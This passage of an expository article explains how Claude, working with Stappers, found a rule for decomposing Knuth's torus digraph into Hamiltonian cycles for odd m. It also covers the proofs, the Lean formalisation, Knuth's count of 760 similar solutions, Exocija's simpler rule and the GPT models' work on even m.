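If none of the coordinates is 0, the cycles bump j, k and i respectively, which is valid. But when m = 3, cycles 0 and 1 both bump k at vertex 011, and no cycle bumps j. Something similar happens at every vertex of the layer that has a 0 among its coordinates. The layer has m vertices with i = 0, m with j = 0 and m with k = 0. Three vertices have two zeros and are counted twice, so there are 3m − 3 such vertices in total.

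Claude could not resolve the conflicts. Although there were only a few, fixing them would have required changing all three cycles, because no decomposition contains the Gray code cycle or a rotated copy of it.

Claude found part of the reason for the failure in exploration 29. According to Knuth, it proved that many plausible arrangements were impossible, and it wrote that this "kills the 'single-hyperplane + rotation' approach entirely". The hyperplane is layer m−1, the only layer in which the design departs from the permutation 012. Claude also concluded that the choice of direction had to be allowed to differ among the three vertices (i, j, k), (j, k, i) and (k, i, j).

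Changing one layer is never enough, with or without the rotation. Suppose a rule uses 012 at every vertex outside layer m−1. If cycle 0 bumps i at some vertex of layer m−1, then it bumps i m times in a row and returns to that vertex after m steps. So cycle 0 must never bump i in layer m−1, and likewise cycle 1 must never bump j there and cycle 2 must never bump k. Only the permutations 120 and 201 satisfy these conditions.

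Suppose that 120 holds at a vertex v of the layer. Cycle 0 then bumps j at v. If 201 held at the vertex whose j is one higher and whose k is one lower, cycle 0 would bump k there and reach the same vertex that it reaches from v, which a cycle cannot do. So 120 must hold at that vertex too. Cycle 1 bumps k at v, so by the same reasoning 120 must also hold at the vertex whose k is one higher and whose i is one lower. Repeating these two steps leads from v to every vertex of the layer. The whole layer therefore has a single permutation, and the rule depends on s alone, which we already know is impossible.

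So a working rule has to depart from 012 in at least two layers or start from something else. The rule Claude found two explorations later varies the permutation within every layer.

### The return to an earlier solution

In exploration 30 Claude went back to a solution that annealing had produced in exploration 20. It noticed that the permutation in each layer depended on only one coordinate, which was j in layer 0 and i in layers 1 and 2.

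This is a very strong regularity. For m = 3, layers 0, 1 and 2 are the only layers, and a direction rule normally consists of 27 separate choices. If the choice in each layer depends on a single coordinate, there are only nine choices, one for each of the coordinate's three values in each of the three layers. This reduces the number of candidates from about 10²¹ to 6⁹, or about ten million.

Claude was right that annealing did not give a general construction, but one of the solutions annealing found contained the pattern Claude needed. Claude had set that solution aside ten explorations earlier.

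Claude still had to work out how the pattern continues for larger m, which a solution for m = 3 does not determine. The value 2 might mean 2 for every m, or it might mean m−1. Layer 1 might be a special layer, or it might represent all the layers between the first and the last. In exploration 31, Claude settled these questions with a Python program that checks whether j is m−1 in layer 0, whether i is 0 in layer m−1, and whether i is m−1 in every layer between.

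Claude ran the program for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 and wrote "Perfect decomposition!" For each m, the three cycles were Hamiltonian and together used every arc.

### Tests, interruptions and the missing proof

Stappers then tested the program for every odd m from 3 to 101. It produced a correct decomposition for all 50 values, covering about 40 million arcs in total. He concluded that the problem was solved for odd m and told Knuth.

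Knuth calls that conclusion reasonable, and adds that the construction still needed a rigorous proof. The tests were good evidence, because if the total shift of one of the cycles had been 3, for example, the program would have failed at every multiple of 3. But if the total shift had been 103, the program would have passed all 50 tests and failed at m = 103. Such a shift would be surprising in a rule that singles out only 0 and m−1, but only a proof can exclude it.

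Claude reached exploration 31 about an hour after the session began, averaging roughly two minutes per exploration. Stappers told Knuth that he had to restart Claude because it sometimes stopped on random errors, and that some of the earlier search results were lost. Despite the instruction to log every run, with "no exceptions", Stappers had to remind Claude to document its progress after every two or three test programs. When he later asked it to go on to even m, it got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its programs correctly, so he stopped the search.

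The mathematical ideas in the successful part of the session seem to have been Claude's. It restated the problem, chose what to try, wrote and ran the programs, and recognised the pattern in the annealing solution. Stappers decided to put the question to a model, kept the session going, and did the more extensive testing. Knuth mentions "guidance/coaching" from Stappers, but his only examples from this part of the work concern record-keeping. Knuth relied on what Claude wrote and what Stappers told him, so smaller suggestions could have gone unmentioned.

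Neither Claude nor Stappers proved that the rule works for every odd m. Rosendahl wrote that a language model had been able "to prove a conjecture" of Knuth's, but the session produced only a program and a record of successful tests. Knuth simplified the program, rewrote it in C, and supplied the proof himself.

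## The rule for odd m and the proof that it works

In the simplified version of the program that Knuth published, the permutation at a vertex depends on its layer s and on one coordinate, which is j in layer 0 and i in every other layer. There are six cases:

| Layer | Condition | Permutation | Cycle 0 bumps | Cycle 1 bumps | Cycle 2 bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m−1 | 012 | i | j | k |
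| s = 0 | j ≠ m−1 | 210 | k | j | i |
| 0 < s < m−1 | i = m−1 | 201 | k | i | j |
| 0 < s < m−1 | i ≠ m−1 | 102 | j | i | k |
| s = m−1 | i = 0 | 210 | k | j | i |
| s = m−1 | i ≠ 0 | 120 | j | k | i |

Each row contains i, j and k once, so for any m the three cycles leave every vertex by different arcs, and every arc belongs to exactly one cycle. Proving that each cycle is a single loop through all m³ vertices is harder.

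The rule uses permutation 102 at most vertices. For m = 101, it does so at 999,900 of the 1,030,301 vertices, or 97%. If it used 102 everywhere, each cycle would split into m² short loops, as with 012. The other five cases cover only 3m² − 2m vertices, and the changes of direction there join each cycle's loops into one.

### The first cycle for m = 3

When m = 3, the only middle layer is s = 1. The table gives the route of cycle 0 and the coordinate the cycle bumps at each vertex. The route runs down the three columns from left to right, then returns from 222 to 022. It starts at 022, as in Knuth's note, because i has just changed to 0 there.

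| Layer | i = 0 | i = 1 | i = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 022, j | 121, j | 220, k |
| 2 | 002, k | 101, j | 221, j |
| 0 | 000, k | 111, k | 201, k |
| 1 | 001, j | 112, j | 202, k |
| 2 | 011, k | 122, j | 200, j |
| 0 | 012, k | 102, k | 210, k |
| 1 | 010, j | 100, j | 211, k |
| 2 | 020, k | 110, j | 212, j |
| 0 | 021, i | 120, i | 222, i |

The coordinates of 022 add up to 4, so it is in layer 1. Its i is not 2, so cycle 0 bumps j, which wraps round to 0. The next vertex, 002, is in layer 2 with i = 0, so the cycle bumps k and reaches 000. That vertex is in layer 0, and its j is not 2, so the cycle bumps k again. It repeats the pattern j, k, k until it reaches 021. This vertex is in layer 0 with j = 2, the only case in which cycle 0 bumps i, so the cycle moves to 121.

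In the second column i is 1, which is neither 0 nor m−1, so the cycle bumps j in layers 1 and 2. It bumps k in layer 0 until it reaches vertex 120, where it bumps i again. In the third column i is 2, so the cycle bumps k in layer 1 and j in layer 2.

Each column is one complete sheet. The cycle finishes each sheet before entering the next, so it bumps i only three times in 27 steps, the fewest possible for a Hamiltonian cycle of D_3(3).

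Every third vertex of the route is in layer 0. Written as pairs (i, j), these vertices are

00, 01, 02, then 11, 10, 12, then 20, 21, 22.

All nine pairs appear, as the return-map lemma requires. Knuth's proof follows the vertices of each cycle between successive visits to a layer. The same argument is shorter when written with the return map on pairs (i, j).

### Cycle 0 goes sheet by sheet

Suppose cycle 0 is at the pair (i, j) in layer 0. Its first step bumps i if j = m−1. Otherwise it bumps k, which leaves the pair unchanged. The cycle does not bump i again until it is back in layer 0, so the value of i after this first step determines the remaining m−1 steps:

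- If the new i is 0, the cycle bumps j in the m−2 middle layers and k in layer m−1. In total, j changes by m−2, which is −2 modulo m.
- If the new i is m−1, the cycle bumps k in the middle layers and j in layer m−1, so j changes by +1.
- For any other i, the cycle bumps j in all m−1 of these layers, so j changes by −1.

The total-shift test from earlier does not apply here, because neither coordinate is a clock that moves by the same amount every time. But we can follow the route directly. Within a sheet, j changes by a constant amount g at each return, where g is −2, +1 or −1. The route can leave a sheet only from j = m−1, so it has always just come from j = m−1 in the previous sheet. In the new sheet it therefore visits

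m−1+g, m−1+2g, m−1+3g, …

and it leaves when it reaches m−1 again. If g is a unit, that happens only after m visits, once j has taken every value. The route then enters the next sheet in the same way. After m sheets it has visited all m² pairs and is back where it started, so the return map is a single cycle.

The steps +1 and −1 are units for every m. The step −2 in sheet 0 is a unit only when m is odd. For m = 5 the visits to layer 0 are:

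02, 00, 03, 01, 04, then

13, 12, 11, 10, 14, then

23, 22, 21, 20, 24, then

33, 32, 31, 30, 34, then

40, 41, 42, 43, 44.

The step of −2 comes from the special case i = 0 in layer m−1, where cycle 0 bumps k instead of j. If the rule used permutation 120 throughout that layer, cycle 0 would move j by −1 in sheet 0 as well, and it would be Hamiltonian for even m too. The rule includes the special case because cycle 1 would not be Hamiltonian without it.

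### Cycle 1 has a clock

Cycle 1 has the simplest rule of the three. In layer 0 it always bumps j, and in the m−2 middle layers it always bumps i, so i changes by −2. In layer m−1 it bumps k, unless i is now 0, in which case it bumps j a second time. That happens when i was 2 at the start. The return map is therefore

(i, j) → (i−2, j+1), with one more added to j when i = 2.

The total-shift test applies to this map, with i as the clock. When m is odd, −2 is a unit modulo m, so i takes each of its m values once before it repeats. Over those m returns, j rises by 1 each time, plus an extra 1 when i = 2. The total shift is m+1, which is 1 modulo m and therefore a unit, so cycle 1 is Hamiltonian for every odd m.

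For m = 5 its visits to layer 0 are:

00, 31, 12, 43, 24, then

01, 32, 13, 44, 20, then

02, 33, 14, 40, 21, then

03, 34, 10, 41, 22, then

04, 30, 11, 42, 23.

Each line starts with j one higher than the line before. Knuth gives the same order for general m in an appendix to the note.

Without the special case at i = 0, the total shift would be m, which is 0 modulo m. Every round of the clock would then end where it began, and the cycle would split into m loops. One extra bump of j per round joins these loops into a single cycle. Cycle 0 therefore cannot bump j at the same vertices, which gives it the step of −2.

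### Cycle 2 goes row by row

Cycle 2 always bumps i in layer m−1, and it bumps i in layer 0 unless j = m−1. In the m−2 middle layers, it bumps j if i = m−1 and k otherwise.

A row is all the pairs with the same j. Suppose first that j is not m−1. Each return raises i by 2, with one bump in layer 0 and one in layer m−1. The row stays the same unless i is m−1 in the middle layers, which happens when the return starts at i = m−2. Then j changes by −2, and the last step brings i from m−1 to 0, so the route enters row j−2 at i = 0.

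In row m−1 the first step bumps k instead of i, so i rises by only 1 per return. The route leaves this row from i = m−1 and again enters the row two lower at i = 0.

The route therefore enters every row at i = 0. In an ordinary row it visits i = 0, 2, 4 and so on. When m is odd, this sequence wraps round from m−1 to 1 and continues through the odd numbers to m−2. In row m−1 the route visits 0, 1, 2, …, m−1 in order. In both cases it visits every i in the row before it moves to the next row. The row number changes by −2 each time, so when m is odd the route reaches all m rows before it returns to the first.

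For m = 5 the visits are:

00, 20, 40, 10, 30, then

03, 23, 43, 13, 33, then

01, 21, 41, 11, 31, then

04, 14, 24, 34, 44, then

02, 22, 42, 12, 32.

This argument uses the fact that 2 is a unit twice, once for the steps within a row and once for the steps between rows. All three return maps are now single cycles of length m², so all three cycles are Hamiltonian, and together they use every arc once. This proves that **Claude's rule gives a decomposition of D_3(m) for every odd m ≥ 3.**

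### What happens at m = 4

The table makes sense for even m too, but the result is not a decomposition. For m = 4, the three "cycles" break up as follows:

| | Lengths of the loops |
|---|---|
| Cycle 0 | 56, 8 |
| Cycle 1 | 32, 16, 16 |
| Cycle 2 | 24, 16, 8, 8, 8 |

The short loop of cycle 0 is small enough to follow by hand:

000 → 001 → 011 → 021 → 022 → 023 → 033 → 003 → 000

It visits layer 0 at 000 and 022, where j is 0 and 2. In sheet 0 each return lowers j by 2, so j alternates between these two values and never reaches 3, where the cycle would bump i. The main route enters the sheet from j = 3, visits j = 1 and then j = 3, and leaves. It misses two of the 16 pairs, and so eight of the 64 vertices.

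In cycle 1 the clock step is −2, so i keeps its parity. When i is even, two returns raise j by 3, which is a unit modulo 4, so all eight pairs (i, j) belong to one loop. When i is odd, two returns raise j by 2, so the eight pairs split into two loops.

Cycle 2 fails both within the rows and between them. In rows 0, 1 and 2, a route that enters at i = 0 visits only i = 0 and i = 2. In each of these rows, the pairs with i = 1 and i = 3 form a closed loop, which gives the three loops of length 8. The rest of row 0 joins the rest of row 2, and the rest of row 1 joins the whole of row 3.

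The same thing happens for every even m. Cycle 0 has two loops, and the shorter one contains m²/2 vertices. For m = 100 that is 5,000 out of a million, so cycle 0 alone looks very close to a solution, but cycle 2 has m+1 loops, or 101 in this case. Even m is also a problem for many other rules, as Park showed with an argument about the signs of permutations.

### What the proof adds to the tests

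Stappers's tests up to m = 101 did not rule out an exception at some larger m, and nobody could have tested much larger values directly. For m = 1,000,001, the digraph has about 10¹⁸ vertices, so a computer taking a billion steps per second would need about 32 years to follow one cycle.

The proof covers that case and all the others. It also explains why the tests succeeded. The only numbers that have to be units modulo m are 1, −1, 2 and −2, and the only prime that divides any of them is 2, so any new prime factors in a larger odd m cannot affect the result. A test measures the lengths of the loops, which would not have shown this by themselves.

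One can also use the proof to find distant parts of a cycle without following it. Cycle 0 enters sheet 0 at the vertex (0, m−1, 2) and spends m² steps in each sheet, so it enters sheet i at (i, m−1, 2−i) after i·m² steps. In the table for m = 3, these vertices are 022, 121 and 220, at the top of the three columns. The same formula gives the cycle's position after 500,000 sheets when m = 1,000,001.

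### Morrison's computer-checked proof

Knuth's note had at least two small mistakes. In the version of 6 March, the rule for cycle 1 in the middle layers has the condition 0 < s < m+1, which Knuth corrected to 0 < s < m−1 by 16 March. Both versions also give i(m−i)(1−i) as the vertex from which cycle 0 leaves sheet i. The middle coordinate should be m−1, as it is in the list of vertices that follows. The printed vertex is usually not in layer 0, since its coordinates add up to 1−i modulo m. In both places the context makes the intended meaning clear, and the argument is sound.

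By 4 March, Kim Morrison, a member of the Lean community, had posted a formal version of Knuth's proof that Claude's construction is correct. Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Knuth heard about Morrison's work from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard and was glad of it, "because I've been getting more errorprone lately". Like Knuth's proof, the check covers only odd m.

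Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, accepts a theorem only if it has a complete proof from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. A reader can therefore be confident that the cases for cycle 2, for example, are all correct without going through them. But *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". A person has to judge that by reading the statement and every definition it uses.

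Knuth's problem has a short statement in Lean. The entry on Knuth's note in Formal Conjectures, a Google DeepMind collection of mathematical statements in Lean, builds it up from a few definitions:

- A vertex is a vector of three numbers modulo m.
- The function bumpAt adds 1 to a chosen coordinate of a vertex.
- The relation cubeAdj holds between two vertices if bumping one coordinate of the first gives the second.
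- A directed Hamiltonian cycle is a permutation of the vertices that always moves along an arc, forms a single cycle and leaves no vertex fixed.

A decomposition then consists of three such permutations, with every arc belonging to exactly one of them.

Small changes to these definitions could make the theorem worthless. If the definition of a Hamiltonian cycle left out the words "forms a single cycle", the rule that uses 012 at every vertex would count as a solution, although each of its "cycles" is m² short loops. Lean would still accept a proof, because the altered statement would be true. The Formal Conjectures entry also includes the fact that m = 2 is impossible. This is a useful safeguard because m = 2 would have a solution under the faulty definition, so its impossibility could not be proved.

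The entry's statement for odd m also differs from the claim that Claude's construction is correct, because it requires only that some decomposition exists. A proof could therefore use any rule that works. To confirm that a Lean proof uses Claude's rule, a reader has to compare its cases with the table at the start of this section. If a case differed from the table but the code still gave three Hamiltonian cycles, the proof would establish the existence theorem but not that Claude's rule works.

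The Formal Conjectures entry also describes even m > 2 as open, which has been out of date since March 2026.

Apart from the meaning of the statement, a reader has to trust the axioms and the software. A Lean author can leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean treats as an extra axiom. Lean shows a warning where "sorry" occurs, but not in every theorem that depends on it. The Lean Language Reference therefore recommends printing the list of axioms that the final theorem depends on, which should contain only Lean's three standard ones. The remaining risks are a flaw in Lean's logic or a bug in the kernel. To guard against kernel bugs, a reader can check the proof with independently written kernels.

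A second Lean version followed in mid-March. AI Beat (2026) reported that Mikito Iwamasa made it with Claude Opus 4.6 and lean4-skills, a toolkit for automatic repair of failed proof steps. Claude wrote the theorems and lemmas, and when Lean rejected a step, a repair agent tried to fix it. (AI Beat also described Claude's construction as the modular Gray code. But that was the route from exploration 4, which cannot be part of any decomposition.)

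The Lean Language Reference recommends its strictest check for proofs that may be misleading, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. Someone first writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, with the same definitions and no extra axioms. In its strictest mode, comparator also runs the proof through several independent kernels. For Knuth's problem, the trusted file would be short because the statement needs only the few definitions above.

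## Knuth's count of 760 similar solutions, and a simpler one

At each vertex, Claude's rule depends only on whether i, j and the layer number s are 0, m−1 or in between. After proving the rule correct, Knuth counted exactly 760 other decompositions of this type that work for every odd m. One of them has a simpler rule than Claude's.

### Stretching a cycle from m = 3

For m = 3, the values 0, 1 and 2 are exactly "0", "in between" and "m−1". Any Hamiltonian cycle of D_3(3) can therefore serve as a set of instructions for larger m. At a vertex (I, J, K) modulo m, with S = I+J+K modulo m, the recipe is:

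1. Replace each of I, J and S by 0 if it is 0, by 2 if it is m−1, and by 1 otherwise. Call the results i, j and s.
2. Let k = s−i−j modulo 3, which gives a vertex (i, j, k) of D_3(3).
3. Bump the coordinate that the small cycle bumps at (i, j, k).

Knuth's example is the vertex 301 for m = 5. Here I = 3 becomes 1, J = 0 stays 0, and S = 4 becomes 2, so k = 1 and the vertex to look up is 101. Claude's cycle 0 for m = 3 goes from 101 to 111, increasing j by 1, so the stretched cycle goes from 301 to 311.

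The 27 vertices of D_3(3) represent very unequal numbers of vertices in the larger digraph. Vertex 112, where i, j and s are all 1, represents (m−2)³ vertices, which is 27 of the 125 when m = 5 and 94% of the total when m = 101. The eight vertices where i, j and s are each 0 or 2 represent only one vertex each, however large m is.

Knuth calls a Hamiltonian cycle for m = 3 *generalizable* if this recipe turns it into a Hamiltonian cycle for every odd m ≥ 3. The proof in the previous section shows that all three of Claude's cycles are generalizable.

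Knuth's example of a cycle that is not generalizable is the first in numerical order, which closes after 75 steps instead of 125 when m = 5. For m = 3, the cycle leaves sheet 1 from a vertex in layer 2 with j = 1. For m = 5, sheets 1, 2 and 3 all inherit the instructions for sheet 1, and the instruction for j = 1 now applies to j = 1, 2 and 3. The cycle can therefore leave each of these sheets at three values of j instead of one, and it leaves at the first it reaches. It visits layer 0 five times in sheet 0, twice in sheet 1, once in sheet 2, twice in sheet 3 and five times in sheet 4. These 15 visits are five steps apart, which makes 75 steps in all.

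The stretched rule also has collisions. For example, it sends both 333 and 423 to 433. From any of the 50 missing vertices, it leads into the same loop of 75 vertices.

Claude's cycle 0 avoids this problem because it leaves a sheet only from layer 0 with j = m−1. The recipe keeps m−1 as a single value, so a larger m adds no new exits.

### The counts

Knuth applied the recipe to every Hamiltonian cycle for m = 3 and then looked for decompositions among the survivors:

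| For m = 3 | Number |
|---|---|
| Hamiltonian cycles | 11,502 |
| Those that stretch to m = 5 | 1,012 |
| Those that stretch to both m = 5 and m = 7 | 996 |
| Those that stretch to every odd m | 996 |
| Decompositions into three Hamiltonian cycles | 4,554 |
| Decompositions that use only generalizable cycles | 760 |

Sixteen cycles pass the test at m = 5 and fail at m = 7. According to Knuth, no larger odd m eliminates any more.

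To count decompositions, Knuth set up an exact cover problem. In such a problem, each option covers some of a list of items, and the task is to choose options that together cover every item exactly once. Here the items are the 81 arcs of D_3(3) and the options are its 11,502 Hamiltonian cycles. Each cycle covers 27 arcs, so every solution consists of three cycles.

There are about 250 billion ways to choose three of the cycles, but a program can skip nearly all of them. One of the three must cover the arc from 000 to 001. All arcs of D_3(3) are alike up to shifting and renaming the coordinates, so each lies on exactly a third of the cycles, or 3,834. After the program picks one of these, another cycle must cover the arc from 000 to 010, and again there are at most 3,834 candidates. This leaves fewer than 15 million pairs to try, and most of them fail at once because the two cycles share an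 arc. For the rest, the program checks whether the 27 remaining arcs form a Hamiltonian cycle.

Running the same search with only the 996 generalizable cycles gives the 760 decompositions, about one in six of the total. This share is surprisingly large, because only about one cycle in twelve is generalizable. If the three cycles of a decomposition were independent, we would expect about three such decompositions. A likely reason for the difference is that the three cycles share one direction rule. A rule with few special cases gives all three a simple form, and simple forms tend to survive stretching.

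In hindsight, the odd case could have been solved easily. Knuth already had a solution for m = 3, and anyone who thought of the recipe could have tried it on one m = 3 decomposition after another, needing about six attempts on average. The missing step was the guess that only 0 and m−1 need special treatment, which Claude made in its last exploration.

### Why generalizable cycles are enough

Knuth calls a decomposition *Claude-like* if its direction rule depends only on whether each of i, j and s is 0, m−1 or neither. Such a rule consists of 27 choices, whatever the value of m.

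**A Claude-like decomposition is valid for all odd m > 1 exactly when each of the three cycles it defines for m = 3 is generalizable.**

The proof uses the fact that each of the 27 choices applies to one vertex when m = 3 and, for larger m, to all the vertices that the recipe matches with that vertex. So each of the rule's three routes for larger m is the stretched version of its route for m = 3.

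If the decomposition is valid for every odd m, then its three routes are Hamiltonian for m = 3 and their stretched versions are Hamiltonian for every larger odd m, so all three cycles are generalizable by definition. Conversely, if all three cycles are generalizable, then the three routes are Hamiltonian for every odd m. The rule assigns a permutation of the three directions to every vertex, so the routes also use every arc exactly once and the decomposition is valid.

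The theorem allows the cycles to be tested one at a time, because two generalizable cycles that share no arcs for m = 3 share no arcs for any m.

This theorem is the only part of the count that Knuth's note proves. The numbers come from computer searches whose programs the note does not include, and it gives no proof that the 996 cycles generalize to every odd m. The finite searches are enough to show that there are at most 760 decompositions, because a decomposition valid for every odd m must be valid for m = 3, 5 and 7, so its cycles must be among the 996. Anyone can repeat these searches. The claim that there are at least 760 also depends on the unproved claim about all odd m. Knuth says that proofs like his proof for Claude's rule exist for this family, but he writes out the details only for Claude's three cycles.

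The count of 760 also leaves out some general solutions for odd m. A rule can single out k, or a value such as 1 or 2, and still work. For example, Park's rule for odd m treats layers 0 and 1 as special, so it is not Claude-like as written, but renaming and shifting the coordinates makes it Claude-like.

### No solution with full symmetry

The original problem is symmetric in i, j and k, so renaming them in a decomposition gives another decomposition. The recipe is not symmetric, because it uses I, J and S, and K matters only through the sum. For example, when m = 5, vertex 322 has an in-between value of K, but the recipe matches it with 112, where k is 2.

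Permuting the coordinates can therefore make a generalizable decomposition no longer generalizable. Knuth tried the rotation that maps ijk to jki and was surprised that 136 of the 760 decompositions remained generalizable. But none remained generalizable under both this rotation and the one that maps ijk to kij.

The two rotations undo each other, so the second must also preserve exactly 136 decompositions. No decomposition belongs to both groups, so one rotation or the other preserves 272 of the 760, and neither preserves the remaining 488.

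If rotating the coordinates only exchanged a decomposition's three cycles, the decomposition would look the same after either rotation and so would survive both. None of the 760 has this symmetry. In exploration 27, Claude had tried to build a decomposition with this symmetry by rotating one cycle to get the other two, but Knuth's count shows that no Claude-like rule could have produced one for all odd m.

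### The rule that uses only j

Knuth wondered whether any of the 760 was "nicer" than Claude's and looked at several without finding one. In early March an anonymous correspondent using the name Exocija sent him one. Knuth added it to the last revision of the note and called it "probably the simplest possible, from the standpoint of computation". It was number 369 on his list, and he wrote that he would have found it himself if he had looked carefully at all 760.

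Exocija told Knuth on 6 March that the proof came from pasting text back and forth between two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Knuth does not say which of the three had the idea for the rule. It has five cases:

| Layer | Condition | Permutation | Cycle 0 bumps | Cycle 1 bumps | Cycle 2 bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m−1 | 201 | k | i | j |
| s = 0 | j ≠ m−1 | 021 | i | k | j |
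| 0 < s < m−1 | none | 012 | i | j | k |
| s = m−1 | j = 0 | 102 | j | i | k |
| s = m−1 | j ≠ 0 | 120 | j | k | i |

To prove that it works, we can compute the return map of each cycle on the pairs (i, j) of layer 0. A condition in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

In layer 0, cycle 0 bumps i unless j = m−1. It bumps i in each of the m−2 middle layers and j in layer m−1. So i usually rises by m−1 in each pass through the layers, which is −1 modulo m, but it rises by m−2 when j = m−1.

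Cycle 1 bumps i in layer 0 if j = m−1, and k otherwise. The middle layers then raise j by m−2, which is −2 modulo m. In layer m−1, the cycle bumps i if j is now 0, meaning j was 2 at the start, and k otherwise.

Cycle 2 bumps j in layer 0 and k in the middle layers. In layer m−1 it bumps i, unless j has become 0, which happens when j started at m−1.

| Cycle | Return map | Step of j | Total shift of i |
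|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (i − 1 − [j = m−1], j + 1) | 1 | −m − 1 ≡ −1 |
| 1 | (i + [j = m−1] + [j = 2], j − 2) | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | (i + [j ≠ m−1], j + 1) | 1 | m − 1 ≡ −1 |

All three maps have the form that the total-shift test requires, with j as the clock. Park states the test in this form, as a "clock-and-carry criterion". The step of j and the total shift of i must both be units modulo m. 1 and −1 are units for every m, but 2 and −2 are units only for odd m. So all three cycles are Hamiltonian for every odd m, and only cycle 1 needs m to be odd.

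For m = 5, cycle 0 visits the pairs of layer 0 in this order:

00, 41, 32, 23, 14, then

40, 31, 22, 13, 04, then

30, 21, 12, 03, 44, then

20, 11, 02, 43, 34, then

10, 01, 42, 33, 24.

Cycle 2 visits them in this order:

00, 11, 22, 33, 44, then

40, 01, 12, 23, 34, then

30, 41, 02, 13, 24, then

20, 31, 42, 03, 14, then

10, 21, 32, 43, 04.

In both cycles, j runs from 0 to 4 in each line, and each line starts with i one lower than the line before. Exocija's note, *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*, shows that the two are the same counter in different coordinates. If x = i+j for cycle 0 and x = i−j for cycle 2, then x stays fixed while j increases, and drops by 1 each time j wraps round. So after q complete rounds and r more returns, cycle 0 is at (−q−r, r) and cycle 2 is at (r−q, r).

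The note applies its return-map lemma without checking the lemma's assumption that no two arcs of a cycle end at the same vertex. This small gap is easy to fill. Wherever a cycle has a choice of directions within a layer, the choice depends on j, and both options, i and k, leave j unchanged. The arcs from vertices with the same j in that layer therefore all go in the same direction, so no two of them end at the same vertex. Park's argument about return maps, described in the first section, gives the same conclusion.

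### Which rule is simpler?

Exocija's rule is simpler to state than Claude's. Besides the layer, it depends only on j, whereas Claude's depends on j in layer 0 and on i in the other layers. It has five cases instead of six, and it departs from its most common permutation at 2m² vertices instead of 3m² − 2m. For m = 101, that is 20,402 vertices instead of 30,401.

Exocija's rule is also as simple as such a rule can be in two respects. It uses only one coordinate in addition to the layer, and a rule that uses the layer alone cannot work. It also departs from 012 in only two layers, which is the minimum for a rule that is 012 in most layers, as the account of Claude's exploration 29 showed. The two layers are adjacent because layer m−1 leads to layer 0.

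Knuth was less sure about the proof, and wrote that the rule "might perhaps not have the simplest proof". He named no rule with a simpler one, and Exocija's rule has a simpler proof than Claude's. In Claude's rule, only cycle 1 has a clock, so cycle 0 needs a separate argument by sheets and cycle 2 needs one by rows. In Exocija's rule, every choice depends on j and no choice affects how j changes, so one test works for all three cycles.

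The proof for Claude's rule has one advantage for readers who have not met return maps, which is that they can see the sheet-by-sheet order of cycle 0 in a printed list of its vertices. Exocija's cycle 0 changes sheets at almost every step, so readers can see its order only by picking out the visits to layer 0.

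## The even case: constructions and proofs from March 2026 on

Claude's rule and Exocija's both need 2 to be a unit modulo m, so neither works when m is even. In the revision of 2 March 2026, Knuth still listed even m as open. Four days later he wrote that the case was "no longer in doubt", because one OpenAI model had written a program for even m ≥ 8 and another had proved it correct. Simpler rules followed, along with two very long draft proofs for them.

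### Claude's second attempt

On 2 March, Stappers had Claude work on even m again for about four hours, after its first attempt had broken down.

According to Stappers, whose message Knuth quotes, Claude made "some progress, but not a full solution". Its last program set part of the rule layer by layer, much as in the odd case, and then ran a search to repair whatever did not fit. The searches used annealing or backtracking until Stappers suggested the CP-SAT solver, which found solutions within seconds.

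CP-SAT is a solver in OR-Tools, Google's free toolkit for optimisation problems. The user describes a problem as a list of variables, each with a limited range of values, and a list of conditions on them. Like a depth-first search, the solver tries values and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It also identifies which choices caused the contradiction and adds a condition that forbids that combination, which can rule out many other dead ends.

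OR-Tools also has a built-in condition for closed routes, AddCircuit. It takes a set of arcs, each with a yes-or-no variable, and requires the chosen arcs to form a single closed route. Three such conditions, one for each cycle, together with the requirement that every arc belongs to exactly one cycle, describe Knuth's problem completely. For m = 8 this takes 4,608 variables, three for each of the 1,536 arcs.

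The faster search gave more solutions for individual values of m, but Stappers already had a solution for every m up to 16. He noticed that Claude spent the last part of the session mostly on speeding up the search "instead of looking for an actual construction". Claude had found the rule for odd m by looking closely at one earlier solution, but Stappers mentions nothing similar for even m.

### The rule from GPT-5.3-Codex

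On 4 March Knuth heard from another friend, Ho Boon Suan in Singapore. Ho had a program, written by OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, that constructs the three cycles for even m ≥ 8. He had tested it for every even m from 8 to 200 and for some random even values between 400 and 2,000. Knuth does not describe how the model found the program's rule.

Let h = m/2. The rule is:

- In layers 0 to m−3, use 012.
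- In layer m−1, use 210 if i is h−1 or h, and 120 otherwise.
- In layer m−2, look up i and j in a table.

*A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* prints the full table, which has 39 lines. For most values of i, the table is simple. If i is between 2 and h−3, for example, the permutation is 102 at j = m−1−i, 210 at j = m−1 and 012 everywhere else. But 27 of the lines deal with four values of i, from h−2 to h+1, and 14 of those lines depend on whether m is divisible by 4. Ho thought that a proof by hand would be "far more chaotic" than the one for odd m.

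The rule is simpler than it looks in the table. Layer m−2 departs from 012 at 5m−4 vertices when m is divisible by 4, and at 5m−3 otherwise. For m = 100, that is 496 of the layer's 10,000 vertices, and together with those in layer m−1, the exceptions make up about 1% of the digraph's vertices. They lie in only two layers, as in Exocija's rule.

Unlike the Claude-like rules, this one singles out values near m/2, which is also why it starts at m = 8. When m = 6, h−2 is 1, and the table has conflicting instructions for i = 1 and i = h−2. Overlaps like this may be one reason Claude found no pattern in its solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8. In a digraph that small, a value such as 2 could stand for 2, h−2 or m−2.

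### From rows to a single cycle

Ho then gave the program to GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had just released, together with a link to Knuth's note. He asked for a rigorous proof for every even m ≥ 8 and some insight into why the rule works, and he also asked whether there were simpler constructions. The model wrote a 14-page paper, dated 6 March, which Ho said he did not have to edit. It contains the proof and the explanation, but no simpler construction.

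The easiest way into the proof is to remove the exceptions. Suppose that layer m−2 used 012 throughout and layer m−1 used 120 throughout. In each round of m steps, the cycles would then make these bumps:

| | m−1 times | Once | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
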